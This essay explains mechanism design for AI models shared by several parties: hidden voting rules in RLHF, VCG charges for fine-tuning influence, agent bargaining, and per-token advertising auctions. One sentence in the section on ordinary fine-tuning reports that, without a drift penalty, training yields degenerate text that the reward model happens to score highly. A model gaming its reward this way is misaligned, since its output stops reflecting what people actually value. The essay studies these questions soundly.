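# Whether influence over a shared AI model should be bought, and whether it can be

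## One model, several parties and a price on influence

A shared model is one AI model, with one set of trained behaviours, that serves parties who disagree about how it should behave. Several hospitals may fine-tune one assistant together, or a government may offer one chatbot to every citizen. Someone must decide whose preferences count, and for how much. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies collective decisions in which only the parties themselves know what they want. Its standard solution is to let the parties pay for influence, with charges set so that no one profits from lying about their preferences. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, dates the start of the field's work on language models to 2023. The proposal raises two separate questions, whether influence over a model that others must also use should be sold, and whether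 the charges would work in practice as they do in theory.

### Why parties share a model

The most obvious reason for several parties to share one model is cost. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city with different specialities. A group here is any party with its own preferences about the shared model. The groups in the paper have the same core values but differ in focus. Training a separate model for each would take a great deal of computing and could raise privacy problems over the data, so they share the cost of one. A public assistant is shared for a different reason, which is to give every citizen the same service. A separate version for each faction would defeat that purpose.

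Suppose an emergency ward wants blunt answers about overdoses, a psychiatric clinic wants guarded ones, and the model they share can't tell which of them is asking. No single set of behaviours satisfies both, so some rule has to decide how the model behaves, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the preferences do. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and three voting rules pick different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choices, elects A. Ranked Pairs, which compares the options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when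 the majorities form a cycle, elects B.

### The rule inside ordinary fine-tuning

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they like better. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses by how much people like them, and then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The adjustment includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without this penalty, training tends to end in degenerate text that the reward model happens to score highly.

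With several groups, the developer can fit one reward model for each. Sun and colleagues study training that looks for the model $\theta$ with the largest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(\theta) \;-\; D(\theta, \theta_{\text{init}}).$$

Here $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score that group $i$'s reward model gives to the responses of model $\theta$, $w_i$ is the weight on group $i$ (in the paper's setting, its number of members), and $D$ is the penalty for distance from the starting model $\theta_{\text{init}}$. A group can gain influence under this formula by getting a larger weight or by submitting a reward model that pushes the trained model further toward the responses the group prefers.

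Standard practice is less explicit. The developer pools everyone's comparisons, ignores who made them, and fits a single reward model. This more or less measures people's preferences where they broadly agree, but it becomes a vote where they disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, or how often people prefer each response to the alternatives. A developer can end up using this rule without choosing it or telling the labellers about it. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this data cleaning alone replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win.

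An unannounced rule can cause unintended harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The feedback records which answer each person preferred but not how much was at stake, so training removes the information. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed it.

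*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a model trained on pooled feedback has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a procedure that draws one labeller at random for each query and follows that person's choice. Whoever recruits the labellers has therefore already set how much weight different people's preferences get, whether or not they realised it. The theorems describe idealised training, with unlimited comparisons in one case and preferences of a simple linear form in the other. A real system only approximates these rules, which makes its weights harder to work out but doesn't make them equal. Conitzer and colleagues call the usual practice a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Selling influence should therefore always be compared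 with some other way of distributing it, because a model that nobody has influenced isn't one of the options.

### What the money would buy

Proposals to charge for influence differ in what the buyer gets. The largest purchase is weight in training, which changes the shared model itself and so affects the answers every other group receives until someone retrains it. Most of the dispute is about this kind of purchase.

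A party can also make a smaller purchase, buying influence over a single output. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a token auction in which each bidder submits a bid, along with a probability for each candidate for the next word or word-piece. The auctioneer can then average the bidders' probabilities in proportion to their bids. If one bidder offers 3 and another offers 1, the first bidder's probabilities get three quarters of the weight. The auction doesn't change the trained behaviours, and influence over the next output is sold separately.

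A group can also pay for a private copy of the model, either its own fine-tuned version or an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a common base model. This settles the conflict because the groups no longer share a model. Where private copies are cheap enough, it is hard to see why two hospital departments should haggle over one set of behaviours. But a private copy doesn't help people who care about what a model says to others, because they object to somebody else's copy. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls such preferences nosy and gives the example of not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb.

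Four terms from economics recur in the argument over payment:

- A mechanism is a rule that turns the groups' reports into a decision about the model and, where money is used, a charge for each group. Sun and colleagues split theirs into a training rule and a payment rule; ordinary fine-tuning corresponds to a payment rule that always charges zero.
- A transfer is a payment of money from or to a group under a mechanism.
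- A truthful mechanism is one under which honest reporting is each group's best strategy whatever the others report. Groups then have no reason to spy on each other or to guess.
- Quasi-linear utility is an assumption about the groups: a party's well-being equals the value it places on the outcome minus the money it pays, with money worth the same to everyone at every level of wealth.

The last of these lets a designer add up what different groups would pay and treat the total as a measure of how much good a decision does. The VCG payment also depends on it. This is the best-known charge that gives groups no reason to misreport their preferences, and it bills each group for the loss its presence causes to the others. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists the conditions for VCG as quasi-linear utility, exact maximisation of total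 welfare and correctly specified payments. It leaves open whether a comparable guarantee is possible for real systems of language-model agents, where the value of outcomes is not quasi-linear and the payments would rest on estimates.

### Three groups and two models

Suppose three groups of equal size share one model, which the provider can train to be cautious or permissive. Group 1 wants the cautious model and would pay up to $50,000 to get it instead of the permissive one. Groups 2 and 3 want the permissive model and would pay up to $30,000 and $10,000 respectively. A thousand dollars is worth 1 unit of well-being to Group 1, which is rich, and 2.4 units to each of the other two groups.

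| Group | Wants | Would pay (thousand dollars) | Well-being per thousand dollars | Stake in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cautious | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | permissive | 30 | 2.4 | 72 |
| 3 | permissive | 10 | 2.4 | 24 |

The cautious model scores higher when outcomes are measured in money (50 to 40), but the permissive model scores higher when they are measured in well-being (96 to 50). Assuming quasi-linear utility rules out this divergence, and much of the later argument depends on whether a designer may make that assumption.

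If we take the money figures at face value for now, the provider could ask each group what the decision is worth to it, add up the answers for each model, train the model with the larger total and charge nobody. If everyone is honest, the provider trains the cautious model. But group 3 can get the permissive model for free by claiming 21 instead of 10, which brings the permissive total to 51 against 50. Any claim above 20 would work. The group with the least money at stake would then decide the outcome, and group 1 would lose a result worth 50 to it. Group 1 can respond by claiming 60, and group 2 by claiming even more. Since claims are free, nothing stops the groups from raising them, and the provider soon learns nothing from them about what the groups want.

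Fine-tuning with several reward models has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues show that a group can still gain by misreporting when developers fix the scale of each reward model, as they normally do to stop a group from simply multiplying all its scores by ten. Suppose a group attaches some positive value to every response but does not rate them all alike. If reports are free, the group gains by understating the value of the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. The proof assumes that every response keeps some chance of appearing after training. A companion theorem, with further conditions on the penalty term, covers most cases in which the group's lowest score is already zero.

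The researchers also tested this on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Each reward model stood in for a group. One pair scored harmlessness and humour, and another scored the quality and faithfulness of summaries. They mixed separately trained models into a set of hybrids and picked the one that best fitted the groups' reports. A group could gain by overstating its size, which takes no knowledge of the other group, or by tilting its scores against whatever the other group liked. The experiment used two artificial groups and a finite set of hybrids. It is evidence that a group can gain by lying in a working training set-up, but it doesn't show whether hospital departments would look for such lies.

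In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined a method that estimates each labeller's preferences and maximises their sum. They found that a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, wipe out nearly all of the achievable welfare. The labeller does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody actually cares about, which pulls the model towards that false preference.

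Results for pooled feedback are more mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labellers have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that labellers do best by answering honestly if they are perfectly consistent. In their analysis, each comparison records only which option a labeller prefers, and the trained model answers in proportion to the labels, so labellers have no way to exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option.

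That finding suggests that counting heads and ignoring strength of feeling would stop exaggeration without money. In the example, the permissive model then wins by two groups to one, and no group can change the result in its favour by lying. But group 1's 50 counts for no more than group 3's 10. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that rules of this kind, which follow a randomly drawn participant, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They did not find that pattern in their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and the loss was limited.

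The theoretical limits are stricter when there are many possible models to choose from. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any truthful method without payments secures at most $1/k$ of the achievable welfare among $k$ labellers, or a third for three labellers. They still consider payments often impractical, and they propose a rule based on the median report that is approximately truthful under extra assumptions about which models training can reach.

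So a designer who wants strength of preference to count must make groups give something up when they make a strong claim, and the parties to the debate disagree about what that should be. Supporters of charges hold that each group should pay real money for its influence, in an amount that leaves it nothing to gain by exaggerating. Opponents of any sale hold that influence over the values of a model that others must live with should not go to whoever pays for it, however well the charge is designed. Supporters of voice credits would give everyone an equal budget of an artificial currency that can only buy votes, so that a group making a strong claim on one issue has less influence left for the others.

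## The case for charging groups for the influence they have

Supporters of charges want strength of preference to count without rewarding exaggeration. Charging a group for changing the outcome makes large claims expensive, so the group has reason to make them only when the outcome is worth the charge. A minority with a lot at stake can then prevail over a majority that cares less, provided the minority pays as much as the majority loses.

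Under this charge, each group pays the amount the other groups lose because of its influence. A group whose report changes nothing pays nothing, however strong a preference it claimed. The provider doesn't set the charge to make a profit, and a group doesn't pay whatever it offered. Supporters can also argue that banning payment doesn't keep groups with more resources from gaining influence, since a large company can still lobby the provider or hire someone to work out which misreport would benefit it most.

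### The VCG payment in the three-group example

The VCG payment works in this way. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) traces it to papers by Vickrey in 1961, Clarke in 1971 and Groves in 1973. Take the three groups again, with group 1 willing to pay 50 (in thousands of dollars) for the cautious model, and groups 2 and 3 willing to pay 30 and 10 for the permissive one. The provider proceeds as follows:

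1. It asks each group what its preferred model is worth to it.
2. It adds up the answers and trains the model with the larger total, here the cautious one, by 50 to 40.
3. It leaves out one group's report, and works out which model would have won and what that model would have been worth to the remaining groups.
4. It charges the group it left out the difference between that sum and what the remaining groups get from the model it actually trained.
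5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for every group.

| Group left out | Cautious to permissive without it | Worth to the others without it | Worth to the others with it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 to 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 to 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Group 1 pays 40 for an outcome it values at 50, so it gains 10. Economists call Group 1 pivotal because its presence changes the outcome. Groups 2 and 3 lose the vote and pay nothing.

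No group can do better by lying on its own. Group 1 could claim 41 or 500 and would still pay 40, because its charge is calculated only from the other groups' claims. If it claimed less than 40, it would lose the cautious model and the gain of 10. Group 3 could still win by claiming 21, as it could when reports were free, but it would pay 20 for a result worth 10. The charge would be 20 because the cautious model, which would have won without group 3, is worth 50 to the other two groups, and the permissive model is worth only 30 to them. Group 2 would have to claim more than 40 to win, and would then pay 40 for a result worth 30.

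The same reasoning works for any number of groups and models. Let $v_j(x)$ be the value that group $j$ reports for model $x$, and let $x^*$ be the model the provider picks. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*).$$

After paying, group $i$ is left with its true value for $x^*$, plus the other groups' reported values for $x^*$, minus the first term of the formula. It can't affect that first term, so it does best when the provider picks the model with the largest sum of its true value and the others' reported values. The provider picks that model if group $i$ reports honestly.

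The guarantee only covers groups acting alone. If groups 2 and 3 each claimed 51, neither would be pivotal, and both would get the permissive model for free. The guarantee also assumes quasi-linear utility. Group 1's payment equals what groups 2 and 3 lose, but they don't receive the money under this rule.

### Charging for weight in fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes a model on several reward models chooses from a continuous range of models, and a group can distort its report in many small ways. Sun and colleagues adapt the VCG payment to this case. Their objective is still the groups' weighted scores minus a penalty for drift. The penalty takes a convex function of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one and averages it over the starting model's responses. The usual choice is the KL divergence, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly training keeps the model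 close to where it started. All scores are at least zero, and each group's scores either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1.

With the KL penalty the best model has a simple form. Each response's probability is proportional to

$$\text{starting probability} \times \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)\Big),$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the score that group $i$ reports for response $x$ and $w_i$ is its size. This makes it easy to see how a group should lie when reports are free. For the KL penalty, the condition in the general theorem comes down to comparing each response with the average score the group gets from the trained model. The group gains by slightly raising its reported score for a response it likes better than that average, or by lowering its score for one it likes less. When the maximum score is 1, a group whose scores are all 0 or 1 has no room left to exaggerate its tastes,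 though it can still overstate its size.

Suppose the emergency ward and the psychiatric clinic each count as one member, $\lambda$ is 1, and the starting model answers an overdose question bluntly half the time and guardedly half the time. The ward scores a blunt answer at 1 and a guarded one at 0.5. The clinic's scores are the reverse. If both are honest, their preferences cancel out, the model stays at an even split, and each gets an average score of 0.75. If the ward falsely scores a guarded answer at 0, the model answers bluntly 62% of the time. The ward's true average rises to 0.81 and the clinic's falls to 0.69.

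Sun and colleagues' charge is

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta^*).$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the training objective without group $i$'s scores, $\theta^*$ is the model trained on everyone's reports, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the model the provider would have trained if group $i$ didn't exist. The drift penalty stays in both terms, which is the only change from the ordinary VCG formula. A group therefore pays for any extra drift it causes, and its charge falls if it prevents drift.

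Without the ward, training would give the clinic an average of 0.81, minus a drift penalty of 0.03, for a total of 0.78. If the ward is honest, the clinic gets 0.75 and there is no drift, so the ward pays the difference of 0.03. If the ward lies, the clinic gets 0.69 minus the 0.03 drift penalty, or 0.66, so the ward pays 0.12.

| | Ward is honest | Ward exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blunt answer | 50% | 62% |
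| Value to the ward | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Charge | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Value minus charge | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Sun and colleagues prove that under this charge each group does best by reporting its scores and its size honestly, whatever the others report. They also prove that the charge is never negative and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. The formula implies the stronger result that an honest group does at least as well as it would if it stayed out and received the other groups' model for free. That free model would be worth 0.69 to the ward, which ends up with 0.72 under the charge.

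The fixed scale of the scores weakens one of the supporters' main claims. If every group's top score is 1, a group can't report that its members care ten times as much as another group's members. As Sun and colleagues set it up, the mechanism gets groups to report their headcounts and relative tastes honestly. To account for a stake like group 1's $50,000, the provider would have to treat $w_i$ as the group's total stake instead of its number of members. The proof would still hold, because a group's value in the model is $w_i$ times its average score.

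The formula also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values. Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't work for Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' values together, or for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that focuses on fairness between groups. Charges that lead groups to report truthfully may exist for such objectives, but a provider would have to check a condition called cycle monotonicity, under which a group can't gain overall by moving through any closed loop of misreports. Sun and colleagues describe this check as complex.

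### How much freedom the provider has

A provider that wants honest reports mostly can't soften its charges, for instance by giving a discount to a group that asks for a lot. Sun and colleagues show that, for training with the KL penalty, any two charging rules that keep reports honest differ in what they charge a given group only by an amount that depends on the other groups' reports. The provider can add or subtract such an amount, but it can't change how the charge varies with the group's own report.

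Group sizes complicate the proof because they are whole numbers, so a group can't grow smoothly from 3 members to 4. Sun and colleagues connect different sizes by using a group that scores every response equally. Such a group has no effect on training at any size, so its report can link one size to the next. The argument requires training to be continuous, meaning that similar reports lead to similar models, and they prove this for the KL penalty and one other common penalty.

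Two further requirements narrow the choice of formula. If the provider never pays groups, a group's charge can't be lower than the adapted VCG charge. If no honest group may end up with a net loss, there are always some situations where the charge can be only slightly higher than the VCG charge. This upper limit is tight only in those situations, so calling the charge "unique" overstates the result a little, but the provider isn't generally free to pick a formula that favors groups more.

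Exact truthfulness also needs exact scores, but a provider has to estimate a model's average score from a sample of its responses. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that the scores the provider uses differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$ for every response. A group can then gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its tastes. For a group of five people and an error of 0.02, that is 0.2, compared with a greatest possible value of 5. If finding a good lie takes more effort than this gain is worth, the group has no reason to look for one. Because the limit must hold for every response, a reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers but badly wrong on a few strange ones has a large $\varepsilon$, which makes the bound weak.

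### What the experiments measured

Sun and colleagues applied the charge to the Llama-2-7B experiments in which lying had benefited the group that lied. They tested both pairings, harmlessness against humour and summary quality against faithfulness, with group sizes of 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. Group 1 lied either by multiplying its size by a factor $\alpha$ or by reporting $\beta$ times its own scores plus $(1-\beta)$ times the other group's. When $\beta$ is above 1, the second method subtracts a multiple of the other group's scores. Bigger lies gave group 1 a model it liked better but raised its charge enough to cancel the gain, and honest reporting gave the best net result in every case.

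Sun and colleagues also ran a test with three groups of sizes 4, 5 and 3, using scores from an earlier paper. One group valued helpfulness, one harmlessness and one humour, and only the helpfulness group misreported its size. The charges below are the differences between the values and net results they published.

| Claimed size as a multiple of true size | Value to the group | Charge | Value minus charge | Total value to all groups |
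|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If the group claims three times its true size, it gets exactly the model it wants, which is worth 4.00 to it. The other two groups get nothing, but would have had 6.51 between them if the group were absent, so it pays 6.51. If it claims one and a half times its size, nothing changes, because the provider picks the same model as it would for an honest claim.

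That last result comes from a simplification. Full training for every combination of reports would have taken a lot of computation, so Sun and colleagues chose from a finite set of blended models and calculated the charges over the same set. When a provider finds the best model in a fixed set, the theory already guarantees that honest reporting is a group's best strategy. The experiments are therefore most useful for showing how much a group gains from a simple lie without charges and how much it loses with them. Real training usually stops short of the best possible model, and the experiments don't test how well the guarantee holds in that case.

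### One extra training run for every group

To calculate exact charges, the provider needs to know which model it would have trained without each group. This takes one extra training run per group, so training a shared model for $n$ groups and billing for it exactly takes $n+1$ runs, while training a separate model for each group takes $n$. Exact charges therefore eliminate the savings on training, which are largely why groups in this setting share a model. Running a single model may still be cheaper afterwards, but a provider that shares a model mainly to save on training has to use an approximation.

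Sun and colleagues propose two. Both compare the final model with the best of a small set of alternatives, instead of the best of all possible models.

The shortcut that needs less computation uses the intermediate versions that developers usually save during the main training run. For each group, the provider finds the saved version that would have suited the others best. This needs no extra training and never gives a negative charge. But the saved versions depend on what the group reported, so a group could in principle lower its bill by lying. Sun and colleagues think the dependence is too complicated to exploit in practice. The shortcut can also undercharge. In the ward's case, honest reports leave the model at its starting point throughout training, so every saved version is the same and the ward pays nothing instead of 0.03.

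The other shortcut is to train a model without the group but stop early. The group's report doesn't affect this comparison model, so honesty is still the best strategy in theory. The provider still has to pay for a short training run for each group. A half-trained model can also suit the other groups less well than the finished shared model does. The charge is then negative, so the provider may have to pay some groups.

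Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between the guarantees a charge offers and the computation it takes. Any charge that gives groups no reason to lie, is never negative and never leaves an honest group worse off than with nothing must come very close to the exact charge in some cases. They leave open whether a method that needs little computation could come that close.

### Groups with budgets and shared values

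The scheme is easiest to defend in the setting Sun and colleagues have in mind, where departments or hospitals share core values. These groups have budgets and are used to paying one another for services. A hospital that doesn't get the tone it wanted still gets an assistant that serves most of its needs. The calculation also assumes that a dollar means roughly the same to each participant, which is more plausible for two hospital departments than for two citizens.

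Even there, each group has to supply a complete reward model, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to score them. Sun and colleagues suggest extending their work to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. But Rawat points out that DPO has the same problem of aggregating conflicting preferences, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback* studies VCG payments for dividing up resources when the parties give preference feedback instead of exact numbers, which is a step towards charges based on comparisons.

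A provider can make a group give up future influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who repeatedly give feedback to a platform. It calls a rule truthful if honest workers end up with more influence or more pay over the whole period than they would get by misreporting. Under a rule based on influence, a worker who exaggerates today has less influence later. Such a rule would suit a model that the provider retrains every month better than one it trains once.

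### Cheap bargaining between AI agents

A provider can run a formal charging scheme for a few hospitals, but most conflicts over shared things are too small or involve too many people for anyone to organise payments. Some writers expect AI to change that. They build on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without regulation. Bargaining is usually hard because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call the time and money this takes transaction costs.

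Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal AI agents could cut these costs far enough to make such deals routine. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma announces a price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. In both examples, any payment goes to the people who bear the harm, whereas the VCG formula only sets what the winner pays.

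Krier's examples concern streets, buildings and public health. He doesn't propose selling influence over a shared model's training, but his idea applies to it fairly naturally. The ward's agent could offer the clinic's agent a payment to accept blunter answers from the model on one topic, and the two agents could settle a hundred such points without a meeting.

Others also expect the costs of bargaining to fall. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, says that AI agents are poised to dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already collapsing them. Krier's and Obadia's views aren't fully independent, since Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay.

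Krier recognises that lower costs don't remove the reason to exaggerate. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, any one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests that the owners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turns these figures into a single offer. He says that exaggerating wouldn't raise an owner's payment, because everyone receives a common price. That is true only if an owner's own figure can't change the price that owner receives, which is how the VCG payment works. Suppose instead that everyone receives the highest figure entered. If three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 120 in total, honest figures give a price of 30 each. But if the third owner claims 40, the deal still goes through at 120, and each owner gets 10 more.

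His other safeguards also make large claims costly. Owners would pay a regular tax on the value they claim for their property, so anyone who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a building would owe tax on that amount. A coalition that blocks a project would have to reimburse the people who lose by it, much as a pivotal group does under VCG.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) suggests that cheap negotiation won't be enough when many parties are involved. It models firms whose automation imposes costs on other firms, and considers whether AI agents could solve this problem by bargaining. The harm one firm does to another is too small to justify a deal between them, although the total harm is large, and each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do. An agreement among all the firms therefore fails even if negotiation is free. The same could happen with a model that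 thousands of organisations share, since each could leave the others to pay for a change that all of them want.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) offers early evidence on how well agents bargain. It tested agents built on language models of various sizes in a task where they could write their own contracts. The agents did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal. Hospitals and departments that share a model are rarely in equal positions, so this is currently a problem for the proposal, though better agents may overcome it.

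Krier offers several responses to the objection that the rich would simply win. Governments or charities could fund a basic agent for people who can't afford one, as the state provides public defenders. Vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, could pay for help with democratic decisions, health care and education. Everyone could also receive a base allocation of computing credits to spend as they like. He expects the cost of all this to fall towards zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A reader who commented on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, disputes the comparison. The reader expects AI agents to differ in ability much more than people do, which would let someone with a stronger agent cheat any payment system.

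Krier would replace payment with equal votes, regardless of wealth, for decisions about community values. His example of such a value is the character of a neighbourhood, but a few paragraphs later he lets a developer buy the residents' consent to an ugly building. So it is hard to tell whether he would use votes or payment to decide the values of a shared model.

Giving everyone a good agent would help people who now lose because they lack the money for a lawyer or the time to negotiate. It wouldn't change what people can afford to offer. If groups 1, 2 and 3 all had excellent agents, they would still report 50, 30 and 10, and the cautious model would still win. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people will pay. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash, even if the sale isn't efficient. Krier therefore leaves it to democratic politics to decide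 who holds which rights before bargaining begins.

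## Bidding for what a model says

A party can also pay to influence a single answer as the model writes it, rather than paying for weight in training. Researchers who study this kind of sale mostly have advertisers in mind, but the hospitals' problem is similar. In both cases, several parties want different things from one piece of text, and the seller has to charge them in a way that gives them no reason to lie. The main difference is that the reader is usually not one of the bidders.

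### One model and one bid from each party

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed an auction that runs once for every token, meaning a word or word-piece. They had in mind a space that a website has already set aside for commercial content. In their main example an airline and a resort share one advert for Hawaii. The auction goes like this:

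1. Each bidder supplies a language model that writes the kind of text the bidder would like, and makes one bid, which is a single number.
2. Each bidder's model reads the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The auctioneer blends these probabilities, with more weight on the higher bids.
4. The auctioneer draws the next token from the blend, charges the bidders and adds the token to the text.
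5. The process repeats until the draw produces a marker that ends the text.

The paper considers two ways to blend. Linear blending averages the probabilities, weighted by the bids. Log-linear blending takes the weighted average of their logarithms instead, then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the next word must be "fly" or "stay". The airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, and their models give "fly" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Linear blending gives "fly" a probability of $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. Log-linear blending gives "fly" a weight of $0.8^{0.75} \times 0.2^{0.25} \approx 0.57$ and "stay" a weight of 0.28, which rescales to a probability of 0.67 for "fly".

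Each blend corresponds to a stage of ordinary training. A developer would get the linear blend by pooling the bidders' training texts in proportion to their bids. Fine-tuning would produce the log-linear blend if the developer averaged the bidders' reward models, weighted by their bids, so this blend is closer to the fine-tuning scheme that Sun and colleagues studied.

To set a charge, the auctioneer needs some idea of which blends a bidder prefers. Dütting and colleagues assume only that a bidder prefers one blend to another if every token's probability is at least as close to its probability in the bidder's own model, and errs on the same side. If a bidder's model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, the bidder prefers 70/30 to 80/20, but the assumption doesn't rank 80/20 against 50/50. A blending rule is monotone if a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse blend by this ranking.

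Dütting and colleagues derive this condition from two modest requirements. A bidder should pay more exactly when it gets a better blend, and whether a higher bid helps it shouldn't depend on what the others bid. They prove that any auction that meets both requirements is equivalent to one with a monotone blend. Linear blending is monotone, but log-linear blending isn't. For example, one bidder's model might give three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, while another's gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal bids, log-linear blending gives the first token a probability of about 56%. A bidder that raises its bid from zero to match its rival's therefore moves that probability away from the 50% they both want.

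A monotone blend permits a charge like the one in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. As with the VCG payment, a bidder pays only when its presence changes the result. The auctioneer fixes the random number behind the draw and works out how the word would change with the airline's bid. Suppose the auctioneer picks "stay" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the blend's probability of "stay", which is 0.8 if the airline bids nothing and 0.35 if it bids 3. A random number of 0.9 gives "fly" whatever the airline bids, so the airline pays nothing. A random number of 0.5 gives "stay" if the airline bids less than 1 and "fly" if it bids 1 or more, so the airline pays 1 even though it bid 3. Over many draws, the airline pays an average of 0.38 per token.

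### A bidder can lie with its model

The charge discourages dishonest bids, but each bidder also supplies a model, which the theory assumes is honest. The airline in the example could get a better result for less money by supplying an exaggerated model. If its model gave "fly" a probability of 1, the same bid of 3 would bring "fly" to 0.8 in the linear blend, which is what the airline wanted, for an average charge of 0.51. No bid would get the airline to 0.8 with an honest model. Even to reach 0.75, it would have to bid 11, for an average charge of 0.94.

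Duetting and Zuo (2025), in *Mechanism design for large language models*, defend the assumption as realistic because a language model encodes preferences in a way that is far from obvious. In a later summary, *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues explain that they don't ask bidders for their full preferences because bidders would have to value every possible set of token probabilities, a harder task than the one language models are trained to do.

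The defence is plausible for subtle manipulation, since nobody can easily predict how a small change in the fifth word will affect the fiftieth. But a crude lie doesn't require that prediction. In the demonstration by Dütting and colleagues, the bidders' models were one version of Google's Bard with a different prompt for each bidder, and an advertiser can rewrite a prompt in a minute to push its brand harder. Sun and colleagues found that equally crude misreports benefited bidders in fine-tuning when reports were free.

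The demonstration mostly worked. As the airline's share of the bids fell from 1 to 0, the text moved from an advert for the airline to a joint advert and then to one for the resort. With two competing hotels, linear blending at nearly equal bids produced a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. Some adverts included a 20% discount or a week's stay for $1,000, which was in neither prompt. A real advertiser would object strongly to this, since it might have to honour the offer.

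The theory also covers only one token at a time, while advertisers care about whole sentences. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes an advertiser that pays for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via..." and then loses the draw for the next word, which should have been its name. A stray "not" could be just as damaging. The advertiser's bill grows with the length of the text. And nothing in the blend represents the reader's interests, which is tolerable in a panel everyone knows is an advert but not in an assistant's answer to a question.

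### Choosing among whole replies

Soumalias and colleagues designed an auction called MOSAIC to deal with these problems. It sells influence over a complete reply and accounts for the user's interests through a reference model, the one that would answer if there were no advertisers. For each question, the platform aims to maximize the same objective as in fine-tuning, which is the advertisers' total value for the reply minus a constant $\tau$ times the drift from the reference model. A larger $\tau$ keeps replies closer to what the user would have got without advertisers.

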